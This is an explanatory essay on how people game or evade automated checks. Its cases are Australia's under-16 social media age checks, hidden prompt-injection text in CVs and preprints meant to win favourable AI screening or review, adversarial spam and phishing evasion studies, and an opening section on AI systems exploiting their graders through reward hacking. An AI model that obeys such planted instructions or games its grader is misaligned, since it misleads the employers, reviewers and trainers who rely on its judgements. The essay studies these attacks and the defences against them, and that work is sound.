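In Kenya, the researchers invited people to manipulate the app. Without any such invitation, some Australian teenagers got past age checks on social media, some job applicants hid text in their CVs, and some scientists planted instructions in their papers. Few needed much technical skill. But many of the Australian children who kept their accounts didn't have to manipulate anything.

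### Australia's ban for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The regulator, eSafety, considers ten large platforms to be covered, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. A court can fine a platform up to A$49.5 million for failing to comply. *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a bill from June that would double that maximum. Children and parents face no penalty, and children can still watch whatever a platform shows to people who aren't logged in.

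Platforms choose their own age checks. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) distinguish between age verification, estimation and inference. Verification relies on evidence such as an identity document. Estimation usually means software guesses someone's age from a picture of their face, and inference means it guesses from what they do online. Most platforms also ask for a date of birth at sign-up, which is the easiest feature to falsify.

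According to eSafety's March progress report, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December. The Irish Times' *One year on from Australia’s social media ban* (2026) gives Meta's count as more than 1.5 million. These are counts of accounts rather than children, and many children had several accounts, including some they no longer used.

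### How many children stayed

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) are the source of the much-quoted figure that more than 85% of under-16s still used the restricted platforms. For *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, they surveyed adolescents just before the ban and again about three months after it began. The figure is easily mistaken for a six-month result because it was published in June, when the ban was six months old.

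At the follow-up, 295 of the 336 participants aged 12 to 15 said they had used at least one restricted platform in the past week. That is 88% of all 336, or about 95% of the 310 who remained after 26 dropped out.

The ban covers accounts, and some of these children were using platforms without one, so this figure isn't the failure rate of the age checks. Of the 295, 183 (62%) said they had used their own account.

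Surveys about accounts give lower figures. *Early days, early insights* (eSafety, 2026) followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 and found that the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% just before the ban to 42.1% in March and April. Older children were more likely to stay. *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) found that only about one in four 14- and 15-year-olds was complying after four months. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reported that 105 of 136 teenagers of the same ages told other researchers in July that they had kept or opened an account.

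eSafety's survey found that 21.7% of children had a TikTok account and 23.3% had a Snapchat account. The headline figure in Reuters' *One-fifth of Australian teens still use TikTok, Snapchat after social media ban* (2026), which comes from industry data, is similar. Those data look much more favourable to the ban, but the headline figure covers only these two platforms.

This evidence does not show how much the ban reduced social media use. In Barnes and colleagues' study, daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 or over. To isolate the law's effect, they compared participants just below 16 with those just above. Only 87 were close enough to 16 for the main comparison, and its margin of error covered almost every possible result.

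### Unchecked accounts, false ages and wrong guesses

eSafety asked 357 children why they still had an account. They could give more than one reason, and these were the most common.

| Reason | Share of children |
|---|---|
| The platform hadn't asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or above | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They got around the restriction by another method, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
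| A parent helped them get around it | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN, which can make a user appear to be in another country | 7.4% |

Half of these children said at least one platform had never asked them to prove their age. In an earlier survey, 66.8% of parents whose child had kept an account said this was because a platform hadn't yet asked for verification.

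Giving a false age is manipulation, but some children had done it long before the ban. One of eSafety's illustrative cases is Jessie, who joined a platform at 12 by claiming to be 14. Two years later, Jessie's age on the platform was 16, so a lie meant to get past an earlier age limit also got the account past the ban.

An age check can give a wrong result without any deception. The software may overestimate the age of an undisguised 15-year-old. Deliberately fooling a face check appears to be the least common of the three routes. At most 12% of the children in the survey reported anything like it, and that category also includes using borrowed identity documents.

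Few children had to try to fool a face check, so that low figure doesn't show that such checks are hard to fool. Two thirds of the under-16 users in Barnes and colleagues' study had met an age check, but the most common kind was a question about their age. Only 63 of the 295, or 21%, reported that a platform had asked for a picture. Reason (2026) cites a poll by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British group that supports internet restrictions, in which 70% of children still using restricted sites called it "easy" to get around the ban.

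### Fifty accounts that claimed to be 16

Kaye (2026) reported for Reuters in July on a test by KJR, the software-testing firm that had run the government's trial of age-checking technology the year before. After the ban began, KJR's staff opened 50 accounts across nine of the ten platforms, giving the user's age as 16 each time. None of the nine asked for proof of age. The tenth, the Australian streaming service Kick, wouldn't let them open an account without it.

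All ten platforms turned away anyone who admitted to being under 16. The test therefore shows that a false birth date was enough to open an account on nine of them, and that face checks were not used at that stage.

It is weaker evidence about what happens later. The platforms say they follow official guidance to start with unobtrusive checks, such as age inference, and to demand proof only when something looks suspicious. A Meta spokesperson objected that the test accounts claimed a permitted age and may not have behaved like those of real under-16s. KJR's director partly answered this by noting that some accounts received ads for youth banking, which suggests that the platforms had some idea of the user's age range. But that range could include 16-year-olds, who are allowed accounts.

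eSafety's findings support KJR's concern more directly. Some platforms weren't using age inference to enforce the ban at all, and others had systems that seemed to take months to flag a child. Some blocked a person who entered an under-16 birth date for only a few hours, so the same person could come back the next day with an older one.

### Trying the face check again

Software that estimates age from a face is least reliable near the age limit. According to Biometric Update, a trade publication, the government's trial reported a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side. With a limit of 16, that zone includes most of the teenagers who want an account. A platform could let people through only if they look at least 19, but many 16- and 17-year-olds would then need another way to prove their age. The law doesn't let platforms rely on government identity documents alone.

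Some platforms made these errors easier to exploit. Before the ban, at least one wrote to users who had already said they were under 16 and offered them an age check. It told eSafety that it wanted to avoid shutting out people who had entered the wrong age by mistake. eSafety thought it was obvious that many children would try the check.

Some platforms also allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, although recommended practice is no more than five. Suppose a 15-year-old has a one in five chance of passing each time (an invented figure). If the attempts were independent, the chance of passing at least once would be

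1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% after five attempts, and

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% after ten.

The same face probably gets a similar estimate each time, so the real increase would be smaller. Still, a child can benefit from the software's random errors without knowing how it works. Some platforms repeated the same face check after a parent reported the account, although eSafety's guidance called for a stronger check.

### What the regulator and the platforms expected

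Both the children's behaviour and the weaknesses in the checks were foreseeable. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined the assumptions behind the ban. Most of the teenagers in the study intended to keep using social media after the ban took effect, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Most young Australians intended to continue using social media*. Before the ban, eSafety had told platforms not to rely on users' declared ages, to stop existing users from raising their age, and to choose checks that are reasonably hard to get around.

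The official trial in 2025 was less thorough. It tested age-checking software on more than 1,000 Australians, and the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D* has a chapter on setting safety margins around an age limit. But some of the trial's advisers told Kaye that it had left out circumvention, including false birth dates. Colm Gannon, one of the advisers, said they had wanted to discuss it but "kept on being told that that wasn't part of the actual trial". The trial could therefore show how well the software worked on people who cooperated, but not how well it would work on teenagers who wanted to keep their accounts.

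The platforms' incentives also conflict with the government's aim of removing under-16s' accounts, because a platform loses a user whenever its checks work. Some platforms made it hard to report a child, in some cases by asking the person reporting to prove they were the child's parent, for example with a lawyer's letter. In June the government accused platforms of setting the ban up to fail. None of this proves deliberate neglect. When eSafety published its update in March, it was still investigating five platforms and had not concluded that any had broken the law.

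Another of the trial's advisers, Amanda Third, told Kaye that platforms were always expected to deal first with users who admitted to being under 16 and to introduce age inference by the middle of 2026. In the July survey that Xinhua reported, only 60 of the 136 teenagers had received an age-verification request.

Bursztyn and colleagues suggest why an easily evaded ban may stay ineffective. Teenagers use social media because their friends do, so leaving may be worthwhile only once enough of their friends have left. A platform that fails to detect most children therefore also gives the others less reason to comply.

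Age checks have had more effect in the UK. Barnes and colleagues cite evidence that access to pornographic websites fell by 30–50% after the checks began, although subscriptions to some VPN services rose more than tenfold. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) says circumvention "appears low", but warns of bias in what people report.

### Hidden text in job applications

Employers have long used software to sort applications. Older programs often searched for keywords, so some applicants added keywords that the software could read but a recruiter couldn't see. Now that language models read CVs, applicants can also use hidden text to tell the model how to judge them. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model treats part of the material it processes as an instruction.

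The available figures come from companies in the hiring business. In October 2025, Evan Gorelick reported in the New York Times that the staffing company ManpowerGroup was finding hidden text in about 10% of the CVs it scanned with AI, or around 100,000 a year. Greenhouse, which makes hiring software, estimated that about 1% of the CVs it processed in the first half of that year contained a trick of this kind. The companies may have counted different things, since hidden text includes old-fashioned lists of keywords. They could count only what they detected, and their figures don't show how often the hidden text changed a decision.

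Even the lower estimate would mean a lot of applications at a company that handles hundreds of millions a year. These applicants had much less reason to hesitate than the branch staff or borrowers in the loan example, because hiding a sentence takes a few minutes and they can send the same CV to every employer. Their main risk is that a recruiter finds the text and rejects them.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, warned designers about this in 2023, when it put prompt injection at the top of its list of the main risks in applications built on language models. One of its examples was a CV with hidden instructions that lead a model to recommend the candidate regardless of what else the CV contains. A company can remove much of the problem by giving the model only the text a human reader would see.

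### Applications written by AI

Far more applicants use AI to write a CV or cover letter than to attack the software that reads it. Whether writing with AI counts as gaming depends on what the employer hoped to learn from the writing.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, 2025) examines applications on the freelance work site Freelancer.com. Before language models were widely available, employers there strongly preferred applicants who tailored their letters to the job. Tailoring a letter took effort, and able workers were more likely to put in that effort. Once the models were widely available, employers no longer showed this preference.

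Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market to estimate what happens if letters reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often than before, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The change in employers' preferences comes from real hiring data. The employers were people rather than software, and letters stopped being a useful proxy for ability because they now took little effort to produce, even if no applicant lied.

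In an earlier experiment, by contrast, Emma van Inwegen, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton gave a random half of nearly half a million jobseekers help with the writing in their CVs (*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, 2023). Those who got help were 8% more likely to be hired, and employers were no less satisfied with them afterwards. Clearer writing may have helped employers see skills that the applicants already had, as adding "SQL" did for the database worker. But the help was limited to correcting spelling, grammar and style, whereas a current model can write the whole application.

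AI screeners can also favour AI-written applications without anyone intending it. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang found that language models tended to prefer CVs they had written over equally good ones by people or other models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. An applicant could exploit this by finding out which model an employer uses, but many would benefit just by choosing a popular one.

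### Hidden instructions in research papers

Journals and scientific conferences ask other researchers to review papers before accepting them. Reviewing is slow and unpaid, and some reviewers have begun giving the work to language models. The company Pangram Labs ran its AI-text detector on the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and the detector classified about 21% of them as entirely AI-generated.

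In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 preprints, which are papers posted publicly before formal review. The authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. The instructions were invisible to an ordinary reader and were written to get a favourable review from any AI system. Zhicheng Lin, in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), examined 18 such papers and found that the instructions ranged from simple demands for praise to detailed guides on how to assess the paper.

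The idea had been public since at least November 2024, when a researcher at the chipmaker Nvidia suggested it on social media as a response to harsh AI-written reviews. Eighteen papers is a tiny number for an archive that receives more than 20,000 a month. The true total is probably higher, because searches find only papers whose instructions resemble known ones, and authors may also have removed the text before posting a public copy.

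Some authors admitted fault, including a co-author at the South Korean university KAIST, who called the hidden text inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from a conference. A professor at Waseda University in Tokyo defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because the instructions always favoured the author. An instruction meant only to catch such reviewers could have asked the AI to include a harmless sign that it had written the review.

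Janis Keuper tested hidden instructions to AI reviewers in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025), using papers submitted to an earlier ICLR, and found that simple instructions could raise the rate of favourable recommendations to as much as 100%. However, many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time without any hidden text. An author whose reviewer used one of those models had little to gain from adding it, and the reviews would have been almost useless for choosing papers even if every author had been honest.

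### How conferences and publishers responded

The organisers of ICML, another large machine-learning conference, responded the same month by declaring that hidden instructions meant to obtain a favourable review were scientific misconduct. ICML had already forbidden its reviewers to use AI, but the organisers compared the instructions to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even if reviewers aren't supposed to accept one. ICLR's rules for 2026 treat a favourable AI-written review obtained this way as a form of collusion, for which both the author and the reviewer are responsible.

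Publishers differed on whether reviewers could use AI. Lin noted that Elsevier prohibited reviewers from using it to assess papers, while Springer Nature allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it.

*Are We There Yet?*, published by Rui Ye and colleagues in December 2024, had already shown that hidden text could control the reviews that language models write. They estimated that manipulating 5% of reviews could push 12% of the papers in the top 30% out of that group. But a conference that banned AI reviewing had no AI system of its own to protect. Individual reviewers had introduced the classifier without permission and had no reason to test whether it could resist manipulation.

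For its 2026 conference, ICML set a trap for reviewers who used AI, as the professor in Tokyo had claimed to be doing. The organisers hid text in the papers they sent to reviewers, so that a review written by AI would probably contain particular phrases. They checked the results by hand and acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. In March 2026 they rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken that agreement. The method catches only people who give the whole file to a model and don't read the output closely, and careful reviewers can avoid it now that ICML has explained it.

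## Attackers who evade detectors

The main difference between evasion and gaming is that an evader is hiding what the detector exists to find, and so can gain only if the detector makes a mistake. A spam message, for example, is still spam however its sender words it. An applicant who games a screening system by hiding keywords in a CV may still be the best person for the job, in which case the employer loses nothing by shortlisting them.

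### Why a spammer and a filter can't both gain

In the Jury and Contestant game, every applicant wants to get in, and Jury wants to accept the qualified ones. So a good student and a college want the same decision, and both gain if the college gets better at recognising good students. Only unqualified applicants want the college to make a mistake, whereas a spammer always wants the filter to make one. Any improvement in catching spam therefore leaves the spammer worse off.

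Publishing a classifier's criteria or raising its threshold makes more sense when honest people also respond to the classifier. If a college publishes what it looks for, good candidates can show it more clearly, but if an email provider published its filter, the people who studied it most closely would probably be spammers. Jury could also raise its threshold from 5 to 7 without losing qualified applicants, because they raised their scores to match. Most people who write honest email never think about filters, so a stricter one will block more of their mail.

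Attackers and defenders want opposite decisions from a detector, but their contest isn't zero-sum. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) point out that an attacker often gains more or less than the defender loses. A spammer might earn a fraction of a penny from a message that wastes a minute of somebody's time. Both sides also spend money on the contest. A defender can therefore succeed without catching every attack, by making attacks cost more than they bring in.

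### Spam filtering as a game

Researchers modelled evasion mathematically well before Hardt and colleagues modelled gaming that way. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues described a game between a Classifier and an Adversary. They believed they were the first to treat the problem systematically.

Their classifier was a naive Bayes filter, the usual kind at the time. It gives each word a weight according to how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds up the weights of the words in a message. In an invented example, "free" has a weight of 3, "pills" 4 and "meeting" −2, and the filter blocks any message that scores above 5. The message "free pills" scores 7, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds the word "meeting", the score falls to 5 and the message gets through.

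Like Contestant, the Adversary makes the lowest-cost change that works, and only if the gain is worth the cost. In the experiments, a spammer gained 20 for getting a message through and lost 1 for each added word, so would add up to about 20 words. The limit reflects the spammer's need for an advertisement that still sells something.

Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that accounts for this behaviour. When a message looks innocent, the filter calculates which spam messages a spammer would have disguised to look like it, and how common those are. They tested both filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list.

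| Filter and manipulation | Spam missed | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no manipulation | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, spammer adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, spammer adds words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, spammer uses synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, spammer uses synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Once the spammer added words, the ordinary filter missed every spam message, while the adversary-aware filter did as well as if nobody had tampered with the mail. It also blocked fewer legitimate messages, because if spammers nearly always disguise their messages, one that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate.

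These results depend on very favourable assumptions. The adversary-aware filter was built with exact knowledge of how the spammer would respond, and the spammer didn't know that the filter had changed. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting in the version where spammers add words, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. The added words became common in spam, so the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate email. Spammers then dropped them, which made them signs of legitimate email again.

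### Padding spam with innocent words

Real spammers don't know a filter's weights. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how much this protects the filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. When nobody was attacking, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter.

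They then estimated how many innocent words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through. Some of their simulated spammers had to guess which words would help, while others could send test messages and see whether the filter blocked them.

| What the spammer does | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 112 | 149 | None |
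| Searches quickly | 59 | 20 | About 3,000 to 4,300 |
| Searches thoroughly | 29 | 9 | About 62,000 to 69,000 |

The more accurate filter was much easier to fool once spammers could test messages, because it put very large weights on some words. Spammers who guessed by adding random dictionary words made their messages look more like spam, because so many others had already tried those words.

A thorough search is more worthwhile when the filter protects more people. Lowd and Meek thought it would be reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to find a word list that gets 10 million emails through. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 tests may be too many. Their companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, studies more generally how much an attacker needs to learn about a classifier to fool it.

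The only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often. Before retraining, word lists built from test messages got 63% to more than 99% of the blocked spam through. After retraining on some of the disguised messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. The test used the same word lists before and after retraining, so it shows that an old list stops working, but a spammer may still find a new one. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that providers can retrain faster than spammers can search.

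Newer filters can have the same weakness. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* reports 2025 laboratory tests on filters built from two older language models, BERT and GPT-2. In some tests, added words made the filters miss every spam message.

### What a threat model has to state

The spammers modeled by Dalvi and by Lowd and Meek have the same goal but different amounts of knowledge, so a filter that is safe from one may not be safe from the other. A threat model is an explicit statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Gilmer and colleagues add that it should also cover whether the attacker or the defender moves first and whether the game repeats.

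An attacker may want to cause a particular mistake, such as making a face-recognition system take them for a named employee, or any mistake at all. They may know every detail of the model or only what they learn by trying inputs, and the defender may limit how many they can try. Researchers often call these extremes of knowledge "white-box" and "black-box", but Apruzzese and colleagues found that papers use the terms inconsistently. One paper's "gray-box" attacker knew roughly as much as another's "white-box" attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping the terms and stating what the attacker knows about each part of the system, including any checks that surround the model.

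An attacker's options depend partly on what the input must still do after it gets past the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five kinds of constraint.

| Constraint | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, with changes that nobody could notice | No convincing case found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
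| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that fools a camera while guards are watching |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain kind of content | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever will unlock a stolen phone |

An attacker's options can depend heavily on who sees the input. Viewers of the boxing match want the stream to stay up, so they will tolerate a cropped picture or a strange border. The guards watching the cameras would stop someone in an obvious mask. If nobody is watching, as when a thief tries to unlock a phone in private, the attacker doesn't have to look normal.

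Spammers and malware authors have even more freedom than the person streaming the match, because they don't have to start from a particular input. A spammer can write a new advertisement from scratch, and a malware author can rewrite a whole program as long as it still does its job. A defence that assumes attackers will make only small changes to an existing message or program therefore doesn't cover most of their options.

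### The advantage of moving last

If an attacker chooses a method before seeing the defender's model, that method produces inputs with a regular pattern. The defender can collect examples and train a new model to recognise them, as Lowd and Meek did with disguised spam. If the defender has to choose its model first, the model must withstand anything an attacker might devise after studying it.

Some researchers have misjudged defences because they were vague about whether the attacker or the defender moves last. Gilmer and colleagues describe how other researchers soon broke several detectors of altered images by designing new alterations to evade them. Such a detector might still help a defender who can respond to attacks after seeing them, but it fails if it must stay unchanged against all later attackers.

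In spam filtering both sides keep moving, so the advantage goes to whoever adapts faster. Suppose a spammer needs five days to find a new word list each time the old one stops working, and the provider needs one day to retrain its filter after a new list appears. Each list then works for one day in every six, or about 17% of the time. If the provider takes five days to retrain, the spammer has a working list half the time. (The figures are invented, and a well-organised spammer would start looking for the next list before the old one failed.)

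Jury could safely move first because it could predict how much people would change in response. A filter's owner can seldom predict a spammer's next trick that precisely, so responding quickly is more useful than moving first.

### Research on tiny changes to images

Much of the research on adversarial examples has concentrated on attackers who start with an ordinary image that the model classifies correctly and may change it only slightly, as judged by some mathematical measure. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences that used much the same rules. The rules make defences easy to compare, but Gilmer and colleagues could find no convincing real case of this constraint, and argued that few real attackers would have any reason to follow it.

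A common example in these papers is someone who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Altering the sign this way takes skill and may not work on a real car. The same person could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

Other examples have similar problems, because the attacker may have to get past people as well as software. A driver might alter a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but people can review the photographs, so hiding the plate from everyone with a spray or mud would work better. Someone posing as an employee to enter a building may meet a guard at the door, so they would prefer a good disguise to glasses that fool only the software.

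An attacker can also keep submitting unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many of the proposed defences made this easier because they reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary images. Gilmer and colleagues also tested a leading defence for models that recognise handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the usual rules. When they altered only the background and left each digit clearly readable, the model got every image wrong.

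They objected to papers that presented the study of tiny changes as a security measure, not to studying them for other reasons, such as learning how neural networks work. Research in the following years was still somewhat removed from practice. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that 63% tested their methods on images and only 5% on detecting malware, phishing or network intrusions. One in five experimented on a real system. Rando, Zhang and colleagues write in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that even the problem of tiny changes is largely unsolved after a decade, and they expect protecting large language models to be harder still.

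### A month of phishing pages

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples among real phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to get visitors to enter their passwords or card numbers. The researchers worked with a security company whose detector uses several image classifiers to check things like logos and login forms. The detector scores how likely each page is to be phishing and sends pages with inconclusive scores to human analysts.

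In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages. Its results were uncertain for 9,174 of the pages connected with the 40 websites that phishers imitated most. Two of the researchers reviewed screenshots of these pages until they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples, by which point they had looked at about 4,600. Most of the other pages they reviewed were just unlike anything in the detector's training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

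The title of their paper refers to a standard research technique. An attacker who knows a model's internal workings can calculate its gradient, which shows how each small change to an input would move the score, and then make the changes that help most. The 100 pages showed little sign of this technique. Phishers had altered the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped it on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. Some pages combined several tricks. Many of these tricks interfere with software that reads text from images, and phishers have used such methods for decades.

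The study shows clearly what evasion looks like, but it is a poor guide to how common evasion is. The researchers found about one plausible case in every 46 uncertain pages, which suggests roughly 200 among the 9,174. But they examined only pages that the detector was unsure about, so the sample left out any phishing page that the detector confidently classified as safe. The study was therefore most likely to miss the most successful evasions, including any that used a gradient.

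The researchers also couldn't prove intent, since a blurred logo might be a deliberate trick or just a bad copy. They acknowledge that they can't rule out gradient-based attacks even on the pages they examined, and that they could be certain only by asking the attacker. Part of their argument is that a phisher who can get a page through by cropping a logo has little reason to do anything harder.

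### What evasion costs the phisher

A phishing page that gets past a detector still has to fool a person. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed screenshots to 470 people and asked which pages were genuine. Half of the participants saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw phishing pages altered to evade a detector.

People recognised 51% of the ordinary phishing pages and 63% of the real evasive ones. If the tricks caused that difference, a phisher who uses them fools a smaller share of visitors but can still fool more people in total, because more pages get past the detector. Suppose a detector blocks 90% of ordinary pages and half of the evasive ones (invented figures), and each page that gets through has one visitor. Out of 1,000 pages, 100 ordinary ones would get through and fool 49 people, compared with 500 evasive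 ones that would fool 185.

The tricks may not be the whole explanation, because the ordinary pages came from an older collection and different criminals had made them, perhaps with more care. In a cleaner comparison, Yuan and colleagues made their own evasive pages. People spotted 85% of the pages with added spelling mistakes, but they spotted pages with a changed background, extra images at the bottom or a visible password no more often than ordinary phishing pages. Some kinds of evasion therefore seem to lose the phisher almost no victims. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so people going about their day would probably catch fewer pages of every kind.

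### A contest to fool seven detectors

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, the number of times the attacker has to try an input on the model. Apruzzese and colleagues used a 2021 contest to show that this measure is incomplete. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter their code to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked to a visitor. Four teams got every page past every detector. The organisers ranked these teams by how few queries they had used.

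| Place | Queries | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Two experts, who finished on day 42 |
| Second | 343 | Led for part of the contest |
| Third | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

The fourth team's attack used about 31 times as many queries as the winners'. But the winners were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky who relied on extensive knowledge of how web pages work, while the fourth team seems to have automated most of its work. A criminal who pays for skilled labour might well prefer the fourth team's method, unless the detector's owner notices 10,000 attempts. The number of days isn't a precise measure of effort either, because the winners deliberately waited to see how their rivals did.

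The contest shows that skilled people can defeat several detectors at once, but the contestants had advantages that phishers usually lack. They could make unlimited attempts, and after each one they saw the exact probability each detector had assigned. A phisher attacking the commercial detector in the July 2022 study would have had to publish a page and wait to see whether it was blocklisted.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that researchers who publish attacks too often assume attackers can probe freely and without limit. In their experiments on an image classifier, standard attacks sent many nearly identical queries in quick succession. A simple monitor that looked for this repetition caught the attacker in 59% to 93% of trials, depending on the attack and the model. An attacker who suspects monitoring can disguise the probing, but this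 takes more queries and may still fail.

### What companies report and worry about

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These low counts are weak evidence that sophisticated evasion is rare, because a news story about a scam may not use either term, and a victim who never discovers an evasion can't report it.

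Eykholt and colleagues reviewed four cases from another public collection. In three of them, security researchers found a weakness or tested a detector. Only the fourth involved criminals, two fraudsters in China who used manipulated images of other people to get past a face-recognition system and issue fake tax invoices. Eykholt and colleagues describe even that attack as closer to brute force than to the methods in research papers.

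Several surveys from 2020 to 2022, summarised by Apruzzese and colleagues, suggest that companies have given these attacks little thought. When Kumar and colleagues asked 28 companies about attacks on machine learning, most didn't know how to respond, and their main worry was that someone might tamper with the training data. A developer told Boenisch and colleagues, "I never thought about securing my ML models." Bieringer and colleagues concluded that most of the developers they interviewed didn't understand the subject well enough to secure a working system, although a third said they felt insecure about it. When Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures, the general reply was "Why do so?"

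These answers are evidence of what developers worry about rather than what attackers do. People who have never considered an attack are unlikely to notice one. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, gave a better-informed reason for doing little. He said that it made little sense to put adversarial examples first when many other, more common attacks already get past detectors. He also thought that the expensive part of an attack was building a tool that could produce many different versions with no recognisable mark in common.

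### Has AI made evasion cheaper?

Language models are good at producing many different versions of a text. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a kit on sale for $6,000 that tests scam emails against spam filters and automatically rewrites any that they block. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers did something similar by trying one word after another. A criminal who used the kit to send a million messages would pay 0.6 cents for each, before other expenses.

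The price doesn't show how well the kit works, and the growth of AI-assisted crime doesn't show that more of it gets past filters. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Organised crime operating like a tech startup'*, reports that one phishing service increased its AI-enabled attacks by 1,380% in 2026. The AI also helped tailor messages to their targets, which may fool more people without getting more messages past filters.

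Laboratory results suggest that phishing could become harder to detect. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) compared phishing emails written by a language model with older ones and found that the new ones were more similar to legitimate mail. These were simulated messages, though, and a filter can also use information that doesn't depend on the wording, such as who sent a message and where its links lead.

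The security industry's accounts differ on how much AI helps attackers. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* covered a warning from the email-security company Proofpoint that AI-written phishing avoids familiar warning signs. The article also presented Proofpoint's own method of detecting it. Two months later, in *2026: The Year of AI Slop*, Proofpoint wrote that despite the hype about AI making email attackers better, "the reality is much sloppier". Both could be true if a few skilled criminals use AI well and most use it carelessly. In *Ask a security trainer*, the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which doesn't sell email filters, considers AI phishing more effective and more widespread, but says people's defences against it remain largely the same.

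The evidence is therefore reasonable that AI has made it cheaper to try new versions of a scam, and much weaker that a larger share of scams now reaches people's inboxes. All of it concerns phishing and spam rather than malware, which has to keep working as a program after each change. Cheaper rewriting affects spam filters mainly by letting spammers change their messages faster. In the retraining example, a spammer who found a new word list in one day instead of five would have a working list half the time instead of 17% of the time, unless the provider also began to retrain more than once a day.

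## AI systems that exploit their own graders

Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers tried one word after another to find the filter's mistakes. Companies that train AI systems run a similar search on a much larger scale, though they would prefer not to find any mistakes. Their systems learn by raising the score they get from a grader, which may be a person, a set of tests or another model. If the grader mistakenly gives a bad answer a high score, training encourages more answers like it.

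### How training finds a grader's errors

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to give helpful answers. Training needs scores for far more answers than people could read, so the company collects a limited number of human judgements and trains a second model, called a reward model, to imitate them. Raters see two answers to the same question and say which is better. From these choices the reward model learns to score any answer, usually on a scale where

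probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

Raters are equally likely to choose either answer when the scores are equal, and have an 88% chance of choosing A when it leads by two points.

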